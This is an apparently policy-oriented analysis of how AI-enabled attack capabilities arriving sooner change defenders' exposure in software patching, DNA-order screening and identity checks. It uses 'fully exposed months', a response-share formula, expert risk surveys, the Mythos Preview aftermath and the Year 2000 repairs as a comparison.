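Cosandal and colleagues use an example to argue that equal improvements from AI can make defenders less safe. Attacker growth starts at 0.15, below both the discovery rate of 0.25 and the spare patching capacity of 0.20, and each flaw gets 34 exploits on average. When both sides' capabilities double, attacker growth rises to 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

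But they don't double every rate. They double how fast attackers attract others, how fast new attackers turn up independently, how fast defenders discover flaws and how fast they patch them. They leave unchanged the rate at which new flaws appear and the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. Their formula gives very different answers for other choices:

| | Before AI | Their example | Attackers also exploit and leave twice as fast | Every rate doubles |
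|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite | About 7 | 34 |

Doubling every rate only makes everything happen twice as fast. Each flaw still gets 34 exploits, but in half the time. If every rate doubles except the one at which new flaws appear, defenders end up much safer than they started.

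It isn't obvious which column is most realistic. In the model, attackers who work faster also leave sooner, so they have less time to attract others. A real attacker with AI might instead stay and use the same flaw against hundreds of organisations, which would be closer to the paper's own example. On the other hand, the example assumes that programmers who use AI don't create flaws any faster, which favours defenders. So the paper shows that equal AI progress can make defenders less safe, but it is poor evidence that this is likely.

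The infinite average also depends on attackers attracting one another indefinitely. In the paper's second model, interest in a flaw fades over time, and the average number of exploits stays finite no matter how slowly defenders work.

The advice on dividing a budget is more robust because it holds for many kinds of attacker behaviour. If discovery and patching speed cost the same to improve, defenders do best when the discovery rate equals their spare patching capacity. In the paper's doubled example, discovery is the slower of the two. In most of the evidence from 2026, though, AI found flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them. This supports Lbath and colleagues' recommendation that funders pay for reviews and patches before paying for more findings.

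However, the model can't represent the 2026 surge. It describes a steady state in which defenders eventually find every flaw, so finding flaws sooner doesn't increase the long-run number of repairs. In 2026, AI uncovered years' worth of old flaws within months. Faghani's model allows for such a temporary surge.

Neither paper fits its model to real attacks. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) shows how to fit the defenders' half. It uses records from open-source projects and a global logistics company, and needs little more than the dates when problems were found and fixed. From these it estimates how many people were working on repairs, with a reported accuracy of 91% to 96%. A company could use this method to learn whether it is fixing problems as fast as it finds them. The records had no data on exploits, so the method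 can't yet estimate how fast attackers are multiplying.

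## How much exposure does an arrival a few months earlier add?

If attackers could break into the water companies' old pump controllers in October 2028, three months sooner than in the original example, the vulnerability window would grow from 12 months to 15. But by October the companies would have replaced more than half of the controllers, so the extra three months would do less harm than three months with no protection.

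Measuring exposure in fully exposed months accounts for this difference. A fully exposed month is one in which attackers have the capability and the defence protects nobody, and two months at half protection count as one fully exposed month. The formulas and worked examples that follow are illustrative and do not come from a published model.

### Counting fully exposed months

Assume for now that attackers try equally hard every month. Then

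*Exposure = the sum of (1 − protection) over every month in the window*

where protection is the share of attacks that the defence stops. If attackers get the capability Δ months sooner, the later months stay as they were and Δ new ones come before them. As long as protection doesn't change much during the new months,

*Added exposure ≈ Δ × (1 − protection at the arrival date)*

An arrival three months sooner adds three months of full exposure if the roll-out has not begun, the equivalent of one and a half if the defence stops half of all attacks during those months, and none if the roll-out is complete by the earlier date.

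For the water companies, protection in January 2029 is two-thirds, so the formula gives one fully exposed month. The exact figure is 1.125, because the companies have replaced only 58% of the controllers by October 2028. Total exposure rises from 2 fully exposed months to 3.125. While coverage is growing, the formula always gives a slightly low answer, and the error increases with Δ.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* applies almost the same measure to real flaws. Qualys, which sells software for managing security flaws, multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the days each one stays vulnerable, and calls the result "Risk Mass". One of its cases is Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool. Attackers started exploiting it in 2022, 30 days before it became public. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated about 33,000 machine-days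 of exposure, equivalent to all of those machines being vulnerable for 82 days.

About 12,000 of those machine-days came in the first 30 days, when no patch existed. If the attackers had started 30 days later, the organisation would have avoided all of them. A 30-day difference would have mattered much less later. Only about 90 machines still had the flaw by day 55, so attackers who started then instead of on day 85 would have added roughly 2,400 machine-days, a fifth as many.

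### When defenders respond to the earlier threat

An earlier threat may also make defenders hurry. The response share, φ, is how many months sooner defenders finish a defence for each month sooner the threat arrives. If the threat arrives three months sooner and φ is 0.3, they finish the defence 0.9 months sooner.

Exposure depends on the gap between the attackers' date and the defenders' schedule. In this example the gap changes by only 2.1 months, assuming that the rest of the roll-out moves forward as a block. In general,

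*Added exposure ≈ (1 − φ) × Δ × (1 − protection at the arrival date)*

If φ is 1, the defence keeps pace with the threat and an earlier arrival adds no exposure. If φ is above 1, an earlier arrival would leave people less exposed than a later one. φ could also be negative, for example if alarm led to a rushed rule that officials then had to withdraw and rewrite. The value of 0.3 used below is an assumption, and estimating the true value would require separate evidence.

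### A DNA example

Suppose AI that helps people make dangerous pathogens reaches attackers three months sooner than expected, at a time when 40% of DNA sellers screen their orders. If that screening stopped 40% of attempts, the earlier arrival would add as much exposure as 1.8 months with no screening (3 × 0.6).

Screening with 40% coverage would probably stop far fewer than 40% of attempts. In the simplified version of IFP's model, it gives only 5% protection if one refusal in ten ends the attempt. An arrival three months earlier then adds 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 months of full exposure, almost the 3 months it would add if no seller screened.

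With a response share of 0.3, the two answers fall to 1.26 and about 2.0. In this example, treating coverage as protection lowers the answer by more than the response does. Making that mistake and ignoring the response gives 1.8, which is still lower than the 2.0 that comes from distinguishing coverage from protection and including the response.

### A software example

Qualys also measured how quickly organisations fixed critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2025, 85% of vulnerable machines still had the flaw on the day CISA added it to its list of such flaws. The figure was 63% after a week, 33% after 21 days and 12% after 90 days.

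Suppose organisations repair another flaw at this pace, but attackers get a model able to exploit it on day 0 instead of day 90. Assume too that the attack rate is constant, every machine matters equally and nobody repairs faster because of the earlier threat. If we join Qualys's figures with straight lines, the earlier arrival adds the equivalent of about 27 days, or 0.9 months, with every machine exposed.

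The short formula would give 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 months, well under half of that. It uses the protection on day 90 for the whole period, although most machines were unprotected at the start. The formula is safe to use only when Δ is short compared with the roll-out. For a longer Δ, the sum has to use the protection in each added month.

Even 0.9 may be too low for most flaws, because a flaw on CISA's list gets more attention than an ordinary one. The figure also covers only one flaw, and a model that can exploit many flaws adds exposure for each one still being repaired. An old controller that will never get a fix, and that nobody has isolated from the network, adds the full three months.

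The exposure added by an early arrival also changes from year to year. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of known exploited flaws were still open 28 days after listing in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. So an attack that arrived a day sooner, around 28 days after listing, added 0.35 days of full exposure in 2025, about 30% more than the year before.

### An identity-check example

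A hypothetical bank is moving its customers from selfie-video sign-in to passkeys, and 36% have one so far. Criminals then get a video generator that defeats the selfie check, three months sooner than the bank expected. The earlier arrival adds as much exposure as 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 months in which no customer had a passkey. This assumes that criminals pick customers at random and attack at a constant rate, that nobody else enrols during the extra months, and that customers with a passkey can no longer sign in by selfie.

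The last assumption is the most likely to fail. If criminals can get round the passkey through the bank's lost-phone procedure, the added exposure is 3 months. If a waiting period and a warning message stop half of these false recoveries, protection is 18% and the added exposure is 2.46 months. Criminals might also give up on a protected customer and try the next one. Each enrolled customer would still be safe, but the bank's total losses would fall by less than 36%.

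A bank that can act quickly may avoid nearly all of the added exposure. Suppose it always needs one month from the first fraud to close the selfie route and send customers to a branch. It is then exposed for one month whether the generator arrives in March or in June, so the response share is 1 and the earlier arrival adds no exposure.

### Starting sooner or delaying attackers

Exposure depends on the gap between the two schedules, so starting the whole roll-out a month sooner reduces it by as much as delaying attackers by a month. If the water companies had begun in December 2026, they would have finished in December 2029, 11 months after attackers got the capability. If they had begun in January 2027 but attackers had got the capability in February 2029, that gap would also have been 11 months. Either change cuts exposure from 2 fully exposed months to 1.68.

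Finishing a month sooner reduces exposure less if the month is saved only at the end of the roll-out. If the companies had kept to their schedule until January 2029 and then squeezed the last year's work into 11 months, exposure would have fallen to 1.83. That is about half the benefit, because everyone would have been just as unprotected when the window opened.

The response share can make starting a defence early better than delaying attackers, because defenders who hurry when a threat comes sooner may also relax when it comes later. With a share of 0.3 in both directions, delaying attackers by a month lets the defence slip by 0.3 months, so the net gain is 0.7 months, while an early start avoids that loss.

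On the other hand, delaying attackers helps every defence against that capability, including those nobody has started, while an early start helps only the defence that gets it and is no longer possible for a roll-out already under way. Different people would also have to act. An AI developer can decide alone to hold a model back, though competitors may release something similar, and the companies that own the controllers can start whenever they find the money, whatever AI developers do.

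### When attacks keep growing

Attackers rarely use a new capability at full strength on the first day, because they need time to learn it, build tools and share them. Suppose attacks start at zero when the capability arrives and grow by the same amount each month, and that the defence protects nobody until it is complete. After *t* months the attack rate is *t* units a month, so the total harm before the defence is complete is half the square of the number of months between arrival and completion. If the capability arrives three months earlier, so that this gap grows from 12 months to 15, harm rises from 72 units to 112.5. That is a 56% increase in harm from a 25% longer gap.

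The reason is that an earlier arrival gives attackers more practice by every later date. In the last month before the defence is finished, they have had 15 months of practice instead of 12.

Harm also grows faster than the window when a roll-out is under way, because fewer people are protected when attackers arrive earlier. The table shows how much total harm rises when the window lengthens from 12 to 15 months. The second column assumes a roll-out like the water companies', which started well before attackers arrived.

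| Attack rate | Nobody protected until the end | Coverage growing steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25% | 56% |
| Growing steadily from zero | 56% | 95% |

All the figures in the second row depend on attacks starting to grow when the capability arrives. If growth depends on something else, such as how many criminals have learned to use AI at all, the attack rate in, say, December 2029 would be the same whichever month the capability arrived. An earlier arrival would add only the attacks made during the three extra months.

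Recent counts show attacks rising from a level already above zero. Rapid7, a security company, found that confirmed exploitation of newly published serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in a year. Qualys counted 131 remotely exploitable flaws in use by attackers in 2022 and 357 in 2025. If attacks started at an ordinary level and doubled over a year, as in Rapid7's figures, lengthening an unprotected window from 12 months to 15 would raise total harm by 38%.

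Fraud has grown more slowly than that. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion. The experts it surveyed in May and June 2026 expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, and many named deepfakes as one cause. These totals include much crime that needs no AI, so they are only a rough guide to how attacks on identity checks will grow.

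Estimates for biology rest on forecasts because there are no attacks to count. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an earlier set of forecasts to estimate the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. Specialists expected that risk to be nearly twice as high in 2030 to 2050 as in the rest of the 2020s. Growth that slow would make almost no difference over three months. A sudden rise after a particular model's release would matter much more, but forecasts averaged over decades can't show one.

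### From months to probability

Counting fully exposed months doesn't measure how likely an attack is. For biology, the most useful source on that likelihood is a survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

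Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026. For some of these scenarios, they also estimated the chance with safeguards in place.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several virology teams at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
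| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, developers of the leading models would have to keep the weights private and protect the models against users who try to bypass their refusals. Major economies would also require DNA sellers to screen both customers and orders.

The last two rows differ by 0.85 percentage points a year, or about 0.07 points a month. If the first represents no protection and the second full protection, each month without protection adds roughly a 1 in 1,400 chance of such an epidemic. The next table applies this to the DNA example. Its last column uses a lower figure from a later survey.

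| Protection from 40% coverage | Response share | Fully exposed months added | Added risk (2025 survey) | Added risk (later survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.09 points | 0.04 points |
| 40% | 0 | 1.8 | 0.13 points | 0.06 points |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.14 points | 0.07 points |
| 5% | 0 | 2.85 | 0.20 points | 0.10 points |

An added risk of 0.13 percentage points is about one chance in 800. Since the epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, a three-month difference adds at least 130 expected deaths.

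This calculation probably gives DNA screening too much credit. The experts judged the whole package, so some of the 0.85 points comes from the safeguards on AI. Part of that package may be impossible to apply to models whose weights are already public. The scenario is also extreme, since it assumes that half of all non-experts could make influenza virus.

The experts were also poor at predicting when AI would match the virologists. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025.

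### Later estimates

Taken literally, that result should have put the yearly risk at 1.5%, but the median estimate for 2028 from the next group the institute surveyed was again 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey, which was planned after o3 had matched the virologists and included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These were different people from the earlier group, and the definition was slightly wider because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, the result suggests that people expect more risk from a test score when it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it.

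The second survey accompanied a laboratory trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI's effect on biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. When they learned the result, their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

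The trial doesn't settle what current models can do. In an IFP essay, staff at one of the trial's funders note that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and bet that later trials will find an effect. Parry and colleagues asked what a larger effect would mean. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the yearly risk would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% in the original survey. The last column of the table above uses this difference of 0.4 percentage points and assumes that full protection would remove all of it.

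A separate calculation gives a figure close to the first survey's. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. That risk rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% if AI can teach both the laboratory work and the planning, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or 1,000 for each fully exposed month. Righetti drew partly on the institute's survey data, so the agreement is weaker support than a fully independent estimate would provide. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

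None of these estimates directly measures the effect of AI advancing sooner than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) comes closer, using four leading AI models as forecasters. Their September forecasts gave a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. Each model then estimated the chance again, assuming faster progress over the next six months, at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. The estimates rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the chance to about 0.67%.

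That factor can't go into the exposure formula because it covers every kind of AI catastrophe and the forecast doesn't estimate how many months sooner any capability would arrive. Alexander (2026) also writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters have yet to show they can handle conditional questions like this one. But in the institute's survey of May and June 2026, both optimists and pessimists among the human experts wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt.

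### Why percentages mislead

The percentage by which an earlier arrival lengthens the window of exposure can mislead, because it depends mostly on how long the window was to begin with.

Suppose a company spends a year installing a fix on its office computers at a steady rate, and finishes 43 days after attackers become able to exploit the flaw. If attackers gain that ability three months sooner, the period when some computers are exposed more than triples. But most of the computers are already fixed when that period begins, so the added exposure is equivalent to leaving every computer unfixed for only about 0.7 months.

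Suppose hardly anyone has a European identity wallet yet, and the wallets will take five more years to reach most people. If attacks arrive three months sooner, the five-year window grows by 5%. That adds nearly three months of full exposure, four times as many as in the company's case.

A percentage increase in exposure is meaningless if the defence would have been ready on the day attackers arrived. The window of exposure would have been zero, so any increase is infinite as a percentage, even one day with a handful of machines unprotected.

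Fully exposed months avoid this problem, but they still can't be added up across defences because the harms differ. If criminals can fool a bank's selfie check for a month, the fraud costs money, much of which may be recoverable. A month in which nobody screens DNA orders will almost certainly pass without an attack, but it carries a small chance of an epidemic.

### The least certain inputs

The number of fully exposed months is easier to estimate than the harm in each one. In the DNA example, changing the protection from 40% to 5% multiplies the number of months by 1.6, and changing the response share from 0.6 to 0 multiplies it by 2.5. Estimates of the probability of an epidemic vary far more. In the first round of the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasters gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results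 and each other's forecasts, which may reflect better information or just a wish to agree.

Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk with AI help is 0.15% to about 13%. The widest uncertainties in that model are how many trained biologists would ever want to cause an epidemic and how bad the worst outbreaks could be, and testing AI models can't resolve either.

The formulas are therefore more useful for comparing ways to protect the same people than for predicting deaths. To choose between starting DNA screening a month sooner and asking a developer to hold back a model for a month, an official needs to know how far sellers would relax if the threat came later and whether competitors would release a similar model anyway. The official doesn't need to know whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%, because it affects both options equally.

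## Can an earlier arrival leave defenders better prepared?

An earlier arrival leaves people less exposed only if the response share is above 1, meaning that defenders finish more than a month sooner for every month sooner that attackers get the capability. This can happen when most of the delay is spent waiting for somebody to act, because a single scare can end years of waiting.

Encryption is the best recent example. After Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, they moved their own migration targets from several years away to the first half of 2027. Years of warnings about quantum computers had not made them move that fast. Suppose another company planned to finish in January 2030 but now finishes in June 2027, and that news of the weaknesses helps attackers find them in January 2028 instead of January 2029. The company finishes 31 months sooner and the attackers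 succeed 12 months sooner, so its response share is 31 ÷ 12, or about 2.6. Under the old plan it would have been exposed for a year, but now it finishes seven months before attackers find the weaknesses.

It matters in this example that defenders found the problem first and kept the details private. The company also has to control its own software, or it can't bring the date forward by 31 months, however worried it is.

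### Christiano's argument and Conjecture's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more general argument of this kind in 2023. He had worked at OpenAI on using human ratings to train language models, and critics said this had made AI more useful and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano replied that faster progress now partly means slower progress later, because finding an easy improvement early makes later jumps in AI smaller. If researchers leave the improvement undiscovered, somebody will probably find it when there is more money and computing power to exploit it, and AI will then improve suddenly.

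Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the most dangerous systems forward by only half a year. The rest of progress depends on processes that take time, such as building up investment, improving chips and training researchers.

The world then loses a year in which AI looks fairly harmless and gains half a year in which it looks alarming. Christiano thought the alarming time was worth more, because people invest more in safety and do more useful research when the danger is close. With his numbers, the trade breaks even if a late year is worth two early ones. More generally, if a one-year acceleration brings the dangerous systems forward by *r* years, it breaks even when

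*value of a late year ÷ value of an early year = 1 ÷ (1 − r)*

If *r* is 0.8, a late year has to be worth five early ones. If *r* is 1, the trade always loses.

Christiano thought acceleration had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, though less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the later slowdown.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought even this was too generous. They argued that so few people worked on leading-edge AI that a seemingly obvious idea could go unused for years, so finding it early does speed up progress. They saw no clear difference between using up easy improvements and making AI more capable. They also pointed out that money and prestige already reward faster progress, and wanted arguments for it to meet a much higher standard of evidence than plausibility.

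Conjecture illustrated the danger with an exponential curve, on which a small step forward now supposedly brings disaster much sooner. Critics pointed out that moving an exponential curve forward by a year brings every later milestone forward by exactly a year, with no extra effect from compounding. But a full year is enough to defeat Christiano's argument, because *r* is then 1, though neither side had measured *r*.

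The value of a late month is easier to judge for calendar-bound defences. Each month brings a power station a month closer to its next shutdown whether or not anyone is alarmed, so late months are worth no more than early ones. The power station would then lose half a year under Christiano's trade. But if a utility hasn't asked for a budget, its early months are worth almost nothing and the trade looks much better.

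### What changed after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a good test, because it was sudden and almost everyone in computer security heard about it. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many businesses mobilised immediately and that practices had changed widely by October, though progress was very uneven. The people interviewed included executives of companies that sell security services, who see many customers but also benefit from the alarm.

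The US government set new deadlines fairly quickly. On 10 June, CISA told civilian federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days, down from the typical two or three weeks. Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, attributes this in part to hackers' use of AI. An agency can meet the deadline without a fix by disabling a vulnerable system or taking it off the internet. CISA (2026) also lets agencies put off lower-risk repairs, so some of the extra speed comes from doing other work later.

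The agencies had 180 days to prepare, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). That period ends on 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules. The new deadlines therefore take full effect eight months after the Mythos announcement, and more than three months after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Most hospitals and water companies don't have to meet these deadlines.

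CISA can move faster in a particular emergency. In late October, it gave agencies only until that Thursday to respond to flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). But attackers were already exploiting the flaws when CISA issued the order.

AI was the main reason for new security spending in a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, but total security spending grew only modestly (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). Muncaster (2026) calls overall funding flat in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*. Large companies may be an exception. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that they are raising their budgets and plan to spend much more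 on tools that monitor how employees use AI and on AI models that find flaws.

Neither of those tools installs an update. Paying to find more flaws may even lengthen the queue, because that was already the fastest stage. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the repairs, which seems a better use of the money.

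There is little sign yet that repairs have become faster overall. The Zero Day Initiative's median wait for a fix has stayed in the same range since 2016, and the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that had a fix fell between September and November. Mozilla and Google's Chrome team did speed up, but both control most of their own repair process. Verizon's figures on installation stop in October 2025, so they can't show whether the alarm helped.

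### Did AI bring the DNA rules forward?

Most of the November 2026 policy on DNA screening was planned before that year's AI news. It came from the executive order of May 2025, 11 months before the Mythos announcement, and was due in August 2025.

AI may still explain why the policy came out when it did. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, relaying *The Washington Post* in August 2026, says that the White House had cut a biosecurity team of about 30 people and at times had nobody working only on biosecurity. It revived the work as fears about AI grew, and OpenAI took part in several briefings with officials. A White House official said that the administration had been developing policy for over a year. Both accounts could be true, since a government can work on a policy for a year without much urgency and then hurry to finish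 it. Outsiders can't tell whether the AI news brought the policy out sooner, or by how many months.

The link to AI is clearer for the policy's predecessor, the 2024 framework, which Mehta and Hopkins trace to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Officials published the framework six months after the order, and more than 13 years after the government's first voluntary guidance. So concern about AI produced the first American requirement quite quickly. But more than three years after the executive order, no federal body has verified a seller's screening under either policy.

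Mehta and Hopkins also count 18 federal actions on screening from 2022 to early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. They attribute the increase to several causes, including AI, the coronavirus pandemic, intelligence about foreign weapons programmes and support from DNA companies. Many of the 18 were letters, reports and bills that never became law. Only the 2024 framework directed anyone to buy from sellers that screen.

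The open letter of June 2026 has similarly mixed origins. Its signatories included the heads of the major AI companies, biologists and former White House officials. The letter, reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), says that the pace of AI makes a law urgent, but that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The Senate bill dates from January, before the letter and Mythos. The House bill followed on 31 August and went to a committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The letter may have helped bring about the House bill, but that bill doesn't stop any orders while it is in committee.

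### The Year 2000 repairs

The effort to fix the year-2000 date problem shows what money and priority can achieve when a deadline is fixed. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, and in 1993 a widely read magazine article warned of serious trouble. Most organisations still did little until the second half of the 1990s.

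US agencies had until the end of March 1999 to repair their most important systems, which left nine months in reserve before 2000. They reported that 27% were ready in November 1997, 61% a year later and 92% at the deadline. Progress sped up from about three percentage points a month to about seven. Agencies had dropped some systems from the list, which made the percentages look better, but the government also eventually spent over $8 billion, compared with its first estimate of $2.3 billion in early 1997.

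Testing was the hardest part to shorten. Congressional auditors found that it took 50% to 70% of a typical project's time and resources. A tax or payment system had to work with every other system that sent it data, so finishing one program early didn't help much if a partner's program wasn't ready.

Agencies saved time mainly by leaving some work undone. They repaired the most important systems first and postponed other projects. Programmers often kept the two-digit years and set the software to read, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. This was much quicker than rewriting every stored date, but it only put off the problem until 2030.

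Very little went wrong on New Year's Day. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so the lack of trouble doesn't prove that all the repairs were necessary. The completion dates are still useful evidence of how quickly the repairs were made.

People planned this work backwards from a known date. If the date had been a year earlier, and everyone had known it from the start, they would probably have done most of the work a year earlier, giving a response share close to 1. But that depends on having enough notice. In November 1998, 39% of the important federal systems weren't ready. Even at seven percentage points a month, finishing them would take another five to six months. If the date had suddenly moved to February 1999, they couldn't all have been finished in time, however alarmed people were.

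Defenders against AI-enabled attacks have a harder job in most respects than those who fixed the Year 2000 problem. They don't know the arrival date, they can't test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, and attackers will look for whatever they missed. The Year 2000 effort is therefore closer to the best case for an emergency programme than to what they should expect. It also shows that a general warning may achieve little until somebody gives a date.

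### When alarm doesn't help

Alarm often fades before the work is finished. The Trump administration closed the White House office for pandemic preparedness and reopened it in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Banks have been slow to act even on direct evidence. A journalist publicly fooled one bank's voice check in February 2023, but some financial institutions were still accepting voiceprints more than two years later.

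A public demonstration also alerts attackers and rival developers. The Mythos announcement in April showed publicly that an AI model could build complete software attacks, which made developing a similar model a safer investment. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months later. It isn't known whether the announcement made Z.ai go faster. If it did, it shortened the time defenders had to use the warning.

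The most serious limit is that some of the remaining work can't go any faster. For a defence already under way,

*Response share ≤ months that defenders can save ÷ months by which the threat moves*

The DNA policy has about nine months left to run from January 2027. If extra money for NIST could cut two of those months, the response share would be at most 0.67 for a threat that arrives three months sooner than expected, and at most 0.33 for one that arrives six months sooner. For a nuclear plant that can install an update only at its next refuelling, the limit is zero.

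A defence's response share gets smaller the earlier the threat arrives, because defenders use up the easiest time savings first. It also shrinks late in a roll-out, when there is less work left to speed up.

### Warnings without the full capability

Much of the benefit of an early arrival comes from alarming defenders into working faster, and a convincing warning can sometimes do that without the arrival. With a response share of 0.3 and a defence that protects nobody until it is complete, an arrival three months sooner makes defenders finish 0.9 months sooner, so it adds 2.1 fully exposed months. If a warning makes defenders finish 0.9 months sooner while the attackers' date stays the same, exposure falls by 0.9 months.

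Mythos Preview was partly a warning of this kind, because the public saw its results while Anthropic restricted access to the model. Schneier calls the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denies that the model is better than others at finding flaws. If he is right, the announcement caused a useful scare without adding much to what attackers could already do. But Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, relays a UK AI Security Institute result in which Mythos Preview completed a chain of attacks that no earlier model had completed, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

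Warnings can also speed up AI, because an impressive demonstration attracts investment. One of Christiano's critics guessed that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought total AI investment was so large that without the release, advanced AI would have come only one to four weeks later. If that is roughly right, ChatGPT sped up progress very little for a warning that persuaded many governments to take AI seriously. But his estimate is also a guess, and the critic thought the money would speed up progress more than ordinary AI investment does.

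The bigger problem is that people often ignore warnings that aren't concrete. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of a man-made epidemic, for example, hardly changed after an AI model matched teams of virologists in a test. Mythos Preview probably got a stronger reaction because it found flaws in programs that people were running. A bank's security team could make its own warning similarly concrete by showing the directors that a cloned voice passes the bank's check.

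### How large is the response share?

Some defences can't start until the capability exists. Mozilla needed an AI model to find most of the Firefox flaws it fixed in spring 2026. If defenders and attackers had both got such models three months sooner, Mozilla would probably have finished about three months sooner, which would be a response share of about 1. The same is true of updates to DNA screening software that deal with a new AI tool, and of a bank that stops using a check as soon as criminals defeat it.

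Most of the work in the three defences doesn't shift in that way. The ranges in the last column are judgements based on a handful of cases, and they assume an arrival a few months earlier than expected.

| Defence | Most responsive part | Least responsive part | Response share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and old infrastructure | Companies repairing their own code: about 1 | Equipment waiting for an outage or replacement: about 0 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
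| DNA screening | Updates to screening software: about 1 | Laws and foreign adoption: about 0 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Identity checks | Payment rules and closing a weak check: up to 1 | Identity wallets: about 0 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

For software, the low end reflects the fact that general repair speed has not visibly improved since April. The high end allows for improvements that the figures don't yet show, and for the new federal deadlines working as intended. A share much above 0.5 would require thousands of organisations, including some with no security staff, to install updates faster.

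DNA screening has the lowest range because it protects few people until most sellers take part. An AI scare can lead to a policy within months, as it did in 2023 and 2024, but the sellers and governments most important for coverage have responded least. An actual attack would probably prompt a much faster response, but that response would come too late to help the attack's victims.

The range for identity checks is wide because it depends largely on individual companies. A finance department can start this week to call people back to verify their identity, but a company may also do nothing for years. Even a worried bank is limited by how slowly its customers adopt passkeys.

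Individual companies can have a response share above 1, as in the encryption example. But the share for each of the three defences as a whole is well below 1, so an earlier arrival would leave people more exposed in all three.
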